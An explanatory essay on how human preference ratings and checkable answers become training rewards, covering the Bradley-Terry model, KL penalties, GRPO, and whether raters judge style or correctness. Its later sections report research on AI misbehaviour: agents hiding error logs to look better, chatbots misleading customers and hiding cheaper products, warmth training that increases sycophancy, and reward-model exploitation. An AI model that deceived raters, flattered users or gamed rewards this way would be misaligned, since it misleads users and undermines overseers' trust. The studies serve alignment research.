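# Human preference ratings as rewards: do they judge how an answer is given or whether it is right?

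## How human comparisons and checkable answers become rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does. The score is called the reward, and the program changes so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. Chatbot developers use it late in training, after a language model has learned to predict the next word in a huge amount of text and has trained on examples of good answers. By then the model can already hold a conversation, and reinforcement learning shifts which of its possible answers it tends to give.

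Developers get the reward from two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and a second model turns their choices into a score, called a preference reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the result, for instance by matching an answer against a known solution or running code against tests. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) treats the two as stages of the same training process, so a modern chatbot has usually been through both.

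People who compare responses can see the tone, layout and reasoning, but often cannot check the answer. Researchers therefore argue over whether a preference reward measures how an answer is given or whether it is right.

### Two replies about a dose

Suppose a user took one tablet of zelvamol, an invented painkiller, at noon. The user is still in pain and asks a chatbot when it is safe to take another. The leaflet allows an adult one tablet every eight hours and at most three in 24 hours.

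One reply correctly tells the user, in two sentences, to wait until 8 pm and take no more than three tablets in 24 hours. The other opens with sympathy, explains under a heading how painkillers wear off, and sets out a timetable in bullet points, but it confidently gives the wrong advice, which is to take another tablet at 4 pm and up to six a day. A rater who doesn't have the leaflet can't tell which reply is right.

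### RLHF: from a rater's choice to a score

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can give different responses to the same prompt. To start RLHF, the developer samples two of these responses, shows them to a rater, and records which one the rater prefers.

Raters use scales such as marks out of ten inconsistently, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives this as the reason for comparing pairs of answers instead. Lambert adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Some comparison interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while others use eight points, which leaves no room for a tie. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to one chosen and one rejected response before training on them.

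The best-known early version is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A single ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a model trained on their rankings learns from data with considerable disagreement.

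As Lambert points out, the chosen response is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of the responses may be right or all may be wrong. If a rater compares the polished reply with a third one that recommends four tablets at once, both are wrong, so a wrong answer enters the data as the preferred one whichever one the rater picks.

The next step is to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. The developer needs a rule connecting scores to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

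P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The formula assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). Writing p(A) as e^(r(A)) and p(B) as e^(r(B)) gives the sigmoid form. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences, not a law of nature.

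If the reward model gives the plain reply 0.4 and the polished reply 1.5, the difference is −1.1. Sigmoid(−1.1) is about 0.25, so the model predicts that one rater in four will prefer the plain reply. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both would not change it.

A score of 1.5 does not mean that a response is good, or even acceptable, because the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. The comparisons also don't determine how scores for different prompts relate to each other. Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would fit the data equally well.

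Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to shrink) is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With the scores above, the loss is about 0.29 when a rater picks the polished reply and about 1.39 when a rater picks the plain one. Unexpected choices therefore change the scores more. If three in four raters prefer the polished reply, these changes balance out when its score is about 1.1 higher than the plain reply's. The formula does not include raters' reasons for their choices.

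The language model then goes back into training. It writes responses to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares each response's score with a running estimate of the expected score. No rater takes part in this stage, and their 31,000 prompts for it had no human labels. Much of the appeal is that a limited number of human comparisons can guide a very large number of updates.

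There is one more ingredient, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity to maximise is

r(response) − β × log(probability now / probability under the starting model)

where β sets how heavily drift counts. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Take the polished reply with its score of 1.5. If training has made it about 148 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 5, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.5. The reply is now worth 1.0.

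The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned from only a limited range of text. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the language model's output close to the samples on which the reward model trained. Far outside that range, a high score may mean very little. Developers can also collect new comparisons on the updated model's responses, refit the reward model and repeat the process.

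### RLVR: from a check to a score

RLVR keeps most of this method but replaces the reward model, which learns from people, with a function that checks answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the objective and its drift penalty. A correct answer earns a fixed reward, 10 in that project, and any other answer earns 0.

The model writes several answers to a question, and a program checks each one. Training then makes the answers that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual reward as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and notes that developers sometimes add a reward for following a set format. Even a verifiable reward can therefore depend slightly on how an answer is presented.

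The check depends on the task. For school word problems, the *Tulu 3* team compared the last number in the response with the known answer. For competition mathematics, the code had to accept other answer formats, because models often ignored the requested one. For instructions with explicit constraints, the team wrote a checker for each type of constraint. About half of the team's roughly 30,000 prompts were of this last type. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists other possible checks: unit tests for code, proof checkers for formal logic, wins and losses in games, and database lookups for factual questions.

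The zelvamol question would count as factual lookup. A developer could store the leaflet's limits, extract the time and the daily maximum from each reply, and compare them. The plain reply would pass and the polished one would fail, and the sympathy and bullet points wouldn't affect the result. But this works only if someone has stored the right answer beforehand and the program can find the answer in the reply. Large-scale RLVR produced reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write a long chain of thought (the reasoning text before the final answer).

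### Scoring answers against their group

A raw reward of 1 doesn't show whether the model did better than usual. On an easy question nearly every attempt earns it, while on a hard one it may be a rare success. PPO deals with this by training an extra model to estimate the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

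advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

This is group normalisation. The advantage is the number that actually drives the update: positive for answers to reinforce, negative for answers to discourage.

Suppose the model answers the zelvamol question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If a right answer earned 10 instead of 1, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. If only one of the eight answers were right, its advantage would rise to about 2.65, so training reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rarer.

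If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from comparing them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that a group with nearly uniform scores contributes almost nothing to training, however many of its answers were wrong. This is one reason to sample many answers per question. The *DeepSeekMath* team sampled 64 for each.

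Some methods, such as *VERPO* (2026), subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The argument against dividing, as Lambert sets it out, is that it gives extra weight to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, because their standard deviation is small. The argument for dividing is that some of these are hard questions the model has only just begun to solve. In the example, when the number of right answers falls from two to one, the advantage of a right answer rises by about half with the division, but by only a sixth without it.

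GRPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. It divides an answer's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it, and stops adjusting the model to change that probability further once the ratio passes a cap. With a cap of 20%, GRPO stops using a batch to raise a good answer's probability once it has reached 1.2 times its original value.

None of this requires a verifiable reward. The original *DeepSeekMath* experiments used a learned reward model to score the answers, and the same arithmetic works on preference scores. Group normalisation sets how strongly to reinforce each answer relative to the others in its group, but it does not affect whether the scores measure the right thing.

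### Four things a reward can respond to

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what they want achieved, not how. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces. It is much less obvious what counts as success for a chatbot, and there are at least four candidates for what the reward should track.

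A rater comparing two pieces of text can only guess at an answer's effect in the world, such as whether the zelvamol user got through the evening without taking too much. To reward that effect, a developer would have to find out what happened afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked their contractors to mark responses as potentially harmful. They dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the text, and replaced it with narrower questions that a rater could answer from the text alone, such as whether the response denigrates a protected group.

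Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on what the user does with it. Eight o'clock agrees with the leaflet and four o'clock doesn't, even if the user finds the plain reply curt and ignores it, or follows the polished one and comes to no harm. Verifiable rewards are meant to measure correctness, but a learned model can also be trained to predict it. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which are trained on labels of right and wrong instead of on preferences.

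A check on the final answer ignores the visible reasoning, meaning the steps that a response shows on the way to that answer. A response could take the interval to be six hours, add incorrectly and still pass by reaching 8 pm. Under the simplest form of GRPO, every word of the response then receives the same advantage, so training reinforces the bad arithmetic along with the correct answer. A process reward model instead scores each step separately. *DeepSeekMath* also tests this approach, giving each word credit for the scores of the steps from that point on.

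Style is whatever can change while the content stays the same, including tone, length, layout and confidence of wording. Adding a heading and a kind opening line to the plain reply changes only its style, as long as 8 pm and the three-tablet limit stay the same. In real examples, style and content usually change together. Lambert illustrates formatting with two answers about sleeping better, one a single sentence and the other with headings and lists, but the longer answer also contains more advice. A rater who preferred it might have liked the layout or the extra advice.

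A rater's choice between two replies can reflect any mix of correctness, reasoning, style and a guess about what the user will do next, but the data records only which reply the rater chose.

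## Deciding whether a preference reward judges the method or the result

Raters who prefer the polished zelvamol reply may have liked the writing or believed the advice. The developer has to vary the writing and the advice separately to find out which.

First keep the result fixed and vary the method, meaning the way a response goes about its task: the steps it shows, its tone and its layout. Then keep the method fixed and vary the result. For the zelvamol question that takes four replies instead of two. Suppose a reward model scores them like this:

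| | Next tablet at 8 pm (right) | Next tablet at 4 pm (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Polished | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Polish adds 1.2 to the score and the right time adds 0.1. By the Bradley-Terry formula, about 77% of raters would pick the polished version of the same advice, but only 52% would pick the right advice over the wrong advice in the same style. This reward therefore mostly tracks the method. If the raters had the leaflet beside them, the gap between the columns would presumably be much larger, and the same test could show that the reward mostly tracks the result.

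### The test on four kinds of task

The test hardly applies to a poem, because the words are the result, and improving the rhythm changes the poem. A developer could vary the number of drafts behind the poem, but the rater never sees them. For someone who wants a poem to enjoy, the text on the screen is nearly the whole result, so a preference reward comes close to judging the result directly.

Every attempt to prove a theorem ends with the same conclusion, the theorem itself. Removing a necessary step from a valid proof should still lower the reward sharply, because the person who asked for a proof wanted the steps. Rewriting the valid proof in friendlier prose should change the reward much less. A mathematician would probably score the versions this way, but a rater who can't follow the algebra might well respond more to the friendlier prose than to the missing step.

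A code patch can fail because of one character, such as a "less than" sign where the program needed "less than or equal to". Someone reading it alongside the correct patch may score the two the same, but only the correct one will pass a test that reaches the last item in the list. Comparing methods while holding the result fixed is harder than it looks, because two patches can pass the same tests even when one is so tangled that the next programmer will have to rewrite it. Some of what looks like a difference in method is therefore a difference in results that shows up later.

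With medical advice, the developer can vary whether the reply agrees with the leaflet, as in the table above, but cannot vary what later happens to the patient.

### The case that preference rewards judge the method

In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy imagines DeepMind training its Go program AlphaGo with RLHF, the way developers train chatbots. AlphaGo actually learned by playing games and getting a reward for winning, and it went on to beat the best human players. With RLHF, the developer would instead show people two board positions and ask which one they like better. The developer would then fit a reward model to perhaps 100,000 of these comparisons and train the program to reach positions that people like. Karpathy calls this reward model a "vibe check" and expects the program would never have become very good.

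He gives two reasons. First, people's impressions of a board can be misleading, because people can like a losing position. Second, and much worse in his view, training would soon find bizarre positions that the reward model scores highly by accident. Chatbots have the same problem. After too much RLHF, a model may answer many prompts with "The the the the", because the reward model happens to give that string a very high score.

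The second reason has little to do with method and result, because a reward model trained on labels of right and wrong would also give accidental high scores outside its training data. So the case for "method" rests on the first reason, which depends heavily on Karpathy's labellers seeing the game before it is over. If they compared two finished games, they would pick the one the program won. Halfway through, they can at best guess who will win, and a strong player guesses far better than a beginner. Their preference is a forecast of the result, and its quality as a reward depends on how well they forecast.

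Karpathy himself thinks RLHF is useful on balance, and he gives two examples in which the preference reward improves the result. Like Lambert, he points out that people can pick a good answer, such as a poem about paperclips, more easily than they can write one. He adds that a reward model strong enough to detect invented facts can train a chatbot to avoid them.

In 2024 Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly run "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale, because winning is so hard to define there. That has partly changed. In a review of 2025 that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy describes how training on automatically verifiable rewards, such as those in mathematics and code puzzles, led models to develop problem-solving strategies that look like reasoning. One of his 2024 examples of a task without an objective reward was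 rewriting Java code in Python, which a developer can often check by running both programs on the same inputs. Another was telling a joke, where a person still has to judge whether it is funny.

Silver and Sutton (2025) make a more general version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the textbook that advises designers to reward what they want achieved. They call the usual reward for chatbots human "prejudgement" because an expert decides whether a piece of health advice or a proposed experiment is good before anyone has tried it. They think this limits what the model can learn, because it can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

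Silver and Sutton want "grounded" rewards instead, which come from the consequences of what the model did. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Grounded rewards can also come from people. Someone who has eaten a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who reads the recipe and approves of it gives a prejudgement. Silver and Sutton also mention using reports of headache pain to improve medicine recommendations. Whether a person's judgement is grounded therefore depends on whether it comes before or after the consequences.

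The line between judging the method and judging the result is less sharp than the cake example suggests. Silver and Sutton include "likes" among their examples of grounded signals, along with profit and exam results. A like is a real event in the world, but a user who likes the polished zelvamol reply at two o'clock hasn't taken the tablet yet, so the like can't reflect what the tablet does.

### The case that approval is itself a result

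A preference reward doesn't prescribe any steps. The rater scores a finished text, and the model can earn a high score in any way that works, including accurate facts, a kind opening line or an invented statistic. In this respect, approval is like a win at Go. A process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, is a much better example of a reward for method. On this view, RLHF rewards a result, but that result is the rater's approval rather than what the developer wanted.

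This distinction affects how a developer should fix preference rewards. A developer could fix rewards that prescribed a method by making them less prescriptive. But if the rewards are for raters' approval, the developer should make it hard for wrong answers to get approval, for example by giving raters the means to check them.

Work on simpler tasks, such as driving a simulated car, suggests that people don't just add up results even when they can see them. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compares two theories of how people choose between short clips of behaviour. Under the first, they prefer the clip with more total reward (the "partial return"). Under the second, they prefer the clip with less regret, meaning its decisions were closer to the best ones available.

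The paper illustrates the difference with two clips of a car and a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car is already about to crash and escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher reward because nothing bad has happened yet. The second shows better driving, and most people would presumably choose it. The paper found that the regret theory led to better results than the partial-return theory. The follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), also treats regret as the better model of human preferences.

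So people may well be judging decisions by consequences they expect but haven't seen. Silver and Sutton would call that prejudgement, yet for the car it works better than counting the results so far, because everyone knows what happens when a car hits a brick wall. It probably works less well for advice to take six tablets of zelvamol, because far fewer people know what the tablets would do.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

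*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical model of what goes wrong when raters see only part of what an AI agent does. The rater forms a belief about the rest, then chooses between two pieces of behaviour according to how good each one is on average under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgments of the full behaviour, so the reward it learns measures how good the behaviour looks to the rater.

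Write G for the true value of what happened and G_obs for the value the rater expects after seeing part of it. There are two possible errors:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues use overestimation and underestimation error to define two ways training can go wrong, both relative to a reference behaviour, usually the best available. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent's behaviour looks better to the rater than the reference does, and the average overestimation error is higher. In *overjustification*, the average underestimation error is lower, but the agent makes this better impression by giving up too much true value. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

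The main example is an agent that installs software while the rater reads the log. Installing a driver is worth 1 point. The agent can stop there or try a second package, which adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6 points, since the rater would mind the concealment. When the log shows only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

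The table gives the average values in two cases. In the first case, the second package has a 50% chance of working, and a rater who sees the short log thinks there is a 50% chance that it hides a failure. In the other case, these chances are 10% and 90%.

| What the agent does | First case: looks worth | First case: is worth | Second case: looks worth | Second case: is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
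| Tries the package, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries the package, hides errors | 4.5 | 3.0 | −2.86 | −3.4 |
| Stops after the driver | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 | 1.0 |

In the first case, the best choice is to try the package and log any errors, but RLHF favors an agent that hides them. A successful installation is worth 11 points whether the agent logs or hides errors. A hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, but the rater thinks the short log is equally likely to come from a harmless stop worth 1, and so values it at −2. The rater therefore values hiding errors at 4.5 on average (the mean of 11 and −2), when the true value is 3 (the mean of 11 and −5). This is deceptive inflation, because the average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero for the agent that logs its errors.

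In the second case the package will probably fail to install, so the agent should stop after installing the driver. But a suspicious rater takes the short log as a sign of concealment and values it at −4.4. RLHF therefore picks attempting the installation with errors shown, because the rater prefers a visible failure to a short log. Compared with stopping after the driver, this reduces the underestimation error from 5.4 to zero but lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5, which makes it overjustification.

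Making the rater more suspicious doesn't solve both problems. With these rewards, hiding errors looks better than logging them unless the rater's suspicion is above five in six. But when the package has less than a one in three chance of working, stopping is the best choice, and no level of suspicion leads RLHF to it. Lang and colleagues also prove a more general result for settings where the same events always look the same to the rater. If RLHF favours a behaviour that isn't truly the best, and doesn't favour the one that is, then the favoured behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

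One possible fix is to model the rater's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and approved because it seemed to grasp a ball, when it was only in front of it. If developers knew what the raters believed they saw, they could treat the approval as a reward for grasping the ball, not for hovering in front of it. Lang and colleagues tested a version of this with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four of their settings, and the corrected version found it in three.

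It failed on the first case in the table. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the comparisons determine only an average value for the two. A reward that assigns an absurdly high value to success with suppressed errors fits the data perfectly. In that case, even a developer who knows exactly what raters believe can't work out from their choices what they want.

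### Feedback after the consequences

Lang and colleagues deal with events that raters didn't see. For most advice, the consequences haven't happened yet, so raters have to predict them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters make this prediction after reading the response, so the response can distort it. A chatbot can then raise its reward by making users too optimistic. They propose asking for feedback in hindsight instead, after showing the rater an outcome.

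Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people come to harm to collect data would be unethical, so a language model simulates the outcomes instead. It works out what happened without reading the chatbot's sales pitch, so the chatbot can't bias the simulation in its own favor, although the simulation can still be wrong.

The main experiment simulates a shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose among three products or leave. Only the chatbot can see the full specifications. Leaving scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,860 when the cheapest suitable product is $1,438 scores about 0.77. For training, another language model played the customer and chose between two conversations, either straight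 away or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement.

With immediate feedback, the average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the true value of the purchases fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71% of customers must have bought something unsuitable. With hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and the true value 0.18. In one conversation, the immediate-feedback chatbot sold a customer a cheap television as 8K, although its specification gave no resolution. The hindsight-feedback chatbot correctly recommended the cheapest 8K television.

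The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large model that simulated them with the small model they were training, the true value fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

They then tested chatbots of both kinds on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each participant talked to one chatbot through ready-made questions and answers, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

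| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first ratings also had no significant correlation with the true value of the decision.

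### Whether the problem is the rater or what the rater sees

These results are good evidence that the problem doesn't come from raters being human. No person gave feedback during the main training runs. A language model judged the conversations, and it rewarded the same false promises when it judged them too early. People do reward correctness when they learn whether an answer was right. In the second experiment, they lowered their ratings of the misleading chatbot by more than a point once they knew what they had bought.

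The experiment changed both the timing and the information raters had, so it is harder to tell whether the timing matters or only the information. The television's specification existed before the sale, so a rater who had it during the conversation could have caught the lie without any simulated future, but Liang and colleagues didn't test that. For a cake or a painkiller, some of the information doesn't exist until someone has tried the product. A developer should know whether the information a rater needs already exists, since looking it up is usually much easier than waiting for it.

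Hindsight feedback also helps only with what the rater learns afterward. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended one for $950 as the only suitable choice, although another for $770 also had them. During training, customers learned whether their own purchase was suitable but nothing about the products they had passed over, so their ratings didn't penalize the chatbot for hiding a cheaper one. Lang and colleagues describe the same kind of gap, but here it occurs after the purchase.

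The rater also has to see far enough ahead to judge the result, which isn't possible with the clip that ends just before the car hits the wall. Liang and colleagues prove that a rater's choices get arbitrarily close to those of someone who sees all the consequences as the number of visible steps, N, grows. The maximum error in comparing two responses shrinks in proportion to γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ), where γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9 and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the error can be as large as 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20 and about 0.05 when N is 50.

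There is still little evidence on how people's ratings change after they act on a chatbot's answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation and asks again when they seem to have acted on it, for instance when a booking confirmation arrives by email. Eight people used it for two weeks, producing 182 conversations and 71 second ratings. Trust and relevance changed most between the two ratings, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants attributed the changes more to checking other sources and reconsidering their options than to the passing of time. With eight people and a p-value of 0.045 for trust, the result is suggestive at best, and the extension can't show that the chatbot's advice caused the later action.

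Feedback based on a real outcome, which Silver and Sutton call grounded, can still reward wrong advice. Suppose the zelvamol user follows the polished but wrong reply, takes the tablet at 4 pm, feels better by 5 pm and gives the chatbot full marks. Feedback from many users would correct this if some of them soon felt ill and blamed the tablets. But if the extra tablets damaged the liver slowly, the ratings would stay high for years.

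## Deciding when tone and style are part of the goal

Many requests have no later consequences to check. Someone who asks a chatbot for a condolence letter wants a kind one, and a letter that gets every name right but sounds cold and official has failed. Kindness is part of the outcome, so a reward that ignored it would measure the wrong thing. For the zelvamol question, the outcome is a safe dose, and it is harder to decide how much a sympathetic opening or a neat timetable should count.

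### Three reasons to want a style

A user can want a style for its own sake, like the kindness of the letter. A style can also help the user understand something, as a timetable does for someone who has to remember when to take tablets. A user can also take a style as a sign of quality, for example by assuming that a chatbot's answer about painkillers is accurate because it sounds confident.

One test of whether a style is part of the goal is whether the user would still want it after learning whether the content is right. If a pharmacist tells the zelvamol user that 8 pm is correct, sympathy is still welcome and a timetable still helps, but confident wording adds nothing because the user can rely on the pharmacist's answer. If the user was told 4 pm and the pharmacist says that is wrong, the user may still have liked the sympathy. But the timetable is now a drawback because it makes the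 mistake easier to follow, and the confident wording is even worse.

By this test, a developer has reason to reward clarity only when the content is right, and no reason to reward confidence for its own sake. If a chatbot hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong, its hedging helps readers judge which answers to doubt. But if training rewards confident wording everywhere, the model will use it everywhere, and readers can no longer use its confidence to judge whether an answer is right.

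### Lambert's defence of style

In *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to his textbook, Lambert responds to critics who dismissed early RLHF as "just style transfer". He argues that style is closely tied to the information itself, which is why a book such as *Sapiens* can become a bestseller by retelling a known story. He also points to Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models, which did very well on Arena, a public website where people compare responses from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. He writes that the accepted explanation is that these models were more succinct, clever and fun than their rivals. He considers making chatbots more fun "delivered value", even if that is all RLHF does.

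The appendix includes answers to the question of what RLHF is from two versions of the Tülu 3 project's 70-billion-parameter model. The first version, trained only on example answers, produced four paragraphs of plain prose. The second had also been through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Its answer was about twice as long, with five numbered points under bold labels and then lists of applications and challenges.

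Lambert considers the information in the two answers similar. But only the longer one explains the core of the method, which is that an agent can infer a reward from comparisons between pairs of actions. The shorter one mentions preferences only in a list of possible kinds of feedback. A reader could prefer the longer one for its content or for its layout, as with Lambert's two answers about sleeping better.

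Lambert himself warns about "chattiness", his word for long answers full of bullet points, bold type and emojis. He thinks people like long answers partly because they feel more thorough or trustworthy on a quick read, which makes length a sign of quality in the sense above. Many developers made their models too chatty. In 2024, one team reported that a model with 7 billion parameters had beaten far larger ones, including GPT-4, on AlpacaEval, a leaderboard judged by a language model. Lambert doesn't believe that any 7-billion-parameter model of the time could match GPT-4 in general use. Padded answers became so common that AlpacaEval and a similar test, WildBench, correct for length. In 2023, the developers of the Qwen models noticed that DPO improved their results with human judges but lowered their benchmark scores.

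Some of this chattiness came from GPT-4 rather than from human taste. In *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 post on Interconnects, Lambert explains that GPT-4 had picked the winning responses in most popular open datasets. GPT-4 tends to favour long answers in its own style, so training on its choices made other models write more like it.

Lambert's defence works for making a chatbot more fun, since people want that for its own sake. It doesn't cover length that only makes an answer look thorough. He gives examples of developers handling this well. Starling Beta, a model from March 2024, rose ten places on Arena with longer answers that he judged helpful to the raters. The Olmo 3 team chose a version of its model that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning over versions that scored higher on chat benchmarks.

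### How much users value style

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used about 85,000 Arena votes to estimate what people value in a response. The model is close to the Bradley-Terry model, but it breaks the score into parts:

value of a response = value of its style + value of the chatbot's capabilities + everything else

Style here covers tone, readability, formatting and length. Capabilities cover benchmark scores, how much text the chatbot can take in, and whether it reasons before answering. The weight on each feature varies with the user and the prompt.

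Caoui then estimated how much of users' gain from newer chatbots came from better capabilities and how much from changes in style. On the study's scale, the value of the available chatbots rose from 4.60 in July 2024 to 6.35 in July 2025. If the 2025 chatbots had kept the average style of 2024, it would have risen only to 5.66. Better capabilities therefore account for 1.06 of the 1.75 points gained, or 61%, and changes in style for the other 39%. Capabilities made up 71% of the gain for coding but only 56% for practical guidance. These figures assume people pick the best chatbot for each prompt. If they stick with one company, the overall share for capabilities is 58%.

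On average, voters slightly preferred a neutral tone to an assertive one, so the results don't support the idea that they simply reward confidence. They disliked tentative answers more, and did so on every kind of task. A chatbot that says it is unsure will tend to lose votes, even when the uncertainty is justified.

Caoui had no record of whether any particular answer was right, so a chatbot's benchmark scores stand in for the correctness of everything it writes. Counting length as style may also overstate the share for style, because longer answers are often more complete. The 39% also combines all three reasons for wanting a style. A vote for an answer that was pleasant to read counts the same as a vote for one that merely looked expert, although the second voter might withdraw that vote after checking the facts.

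### Whose taste the reward should follow

An average also hides differences between users. Caoui found that preferences for capabilities varied more between prompts than between people, while preferences for tone, readability and formatting varied more between people than between prompts. People largely agree that they want a capable chatbot, but disagree more about how it should write.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked 20 chatbots separately for each of 115 active Arena users and compared these rankings with the overall one. A correlation of 1 would mean that a user's ranking matched the overall ranking exactly, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings, which change a little after each result.

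Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users, but the figure of 0.04 probably exaggerates how poor. Users submitted an average of 59 queries each, so a typical chatbot appeared in only about six of a user's comparisons, and a few lucky wins could put it near the top. Elo rankings computed from the same votes were clearly linked to the overall ranking. Users also asked about different topics, so differences between their rankings needn't reflect different tastes in style.

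Larger samples show differences too. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected preferences from 23,404 people on 28 models. Their preferences differed most by age, which changed a model's rank by an average of 2.8 places.

A reward model trained on everyone's choices learns something like the average taste, which may suit few people. This matters less for correctness, because the safe dose of zelvamol doesn't depend on which answer people prefer. It makes sense to aim to give everyone the same correct content and let users choose the tone, as ChatGPT now does to some extent.

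### What happens when developers train for warmth

Letting users choose the tone is safe only if the content stays the same when the tone changes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether it does in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 responses in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, instructing it to make the tone warmer but keep the meaning and facts. They then trained five language models, ranging from Llama-8b (8 billion parameters) to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses. The training used only these examples, with no reward or raters.

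The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, smaller than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

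Ibrahim and colleagues measured sycophancy by adding a wrong belief to the question, such as that London is the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests could easily have missed the problem. Adjusting for answer length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points, so shorter answers explain little of it.

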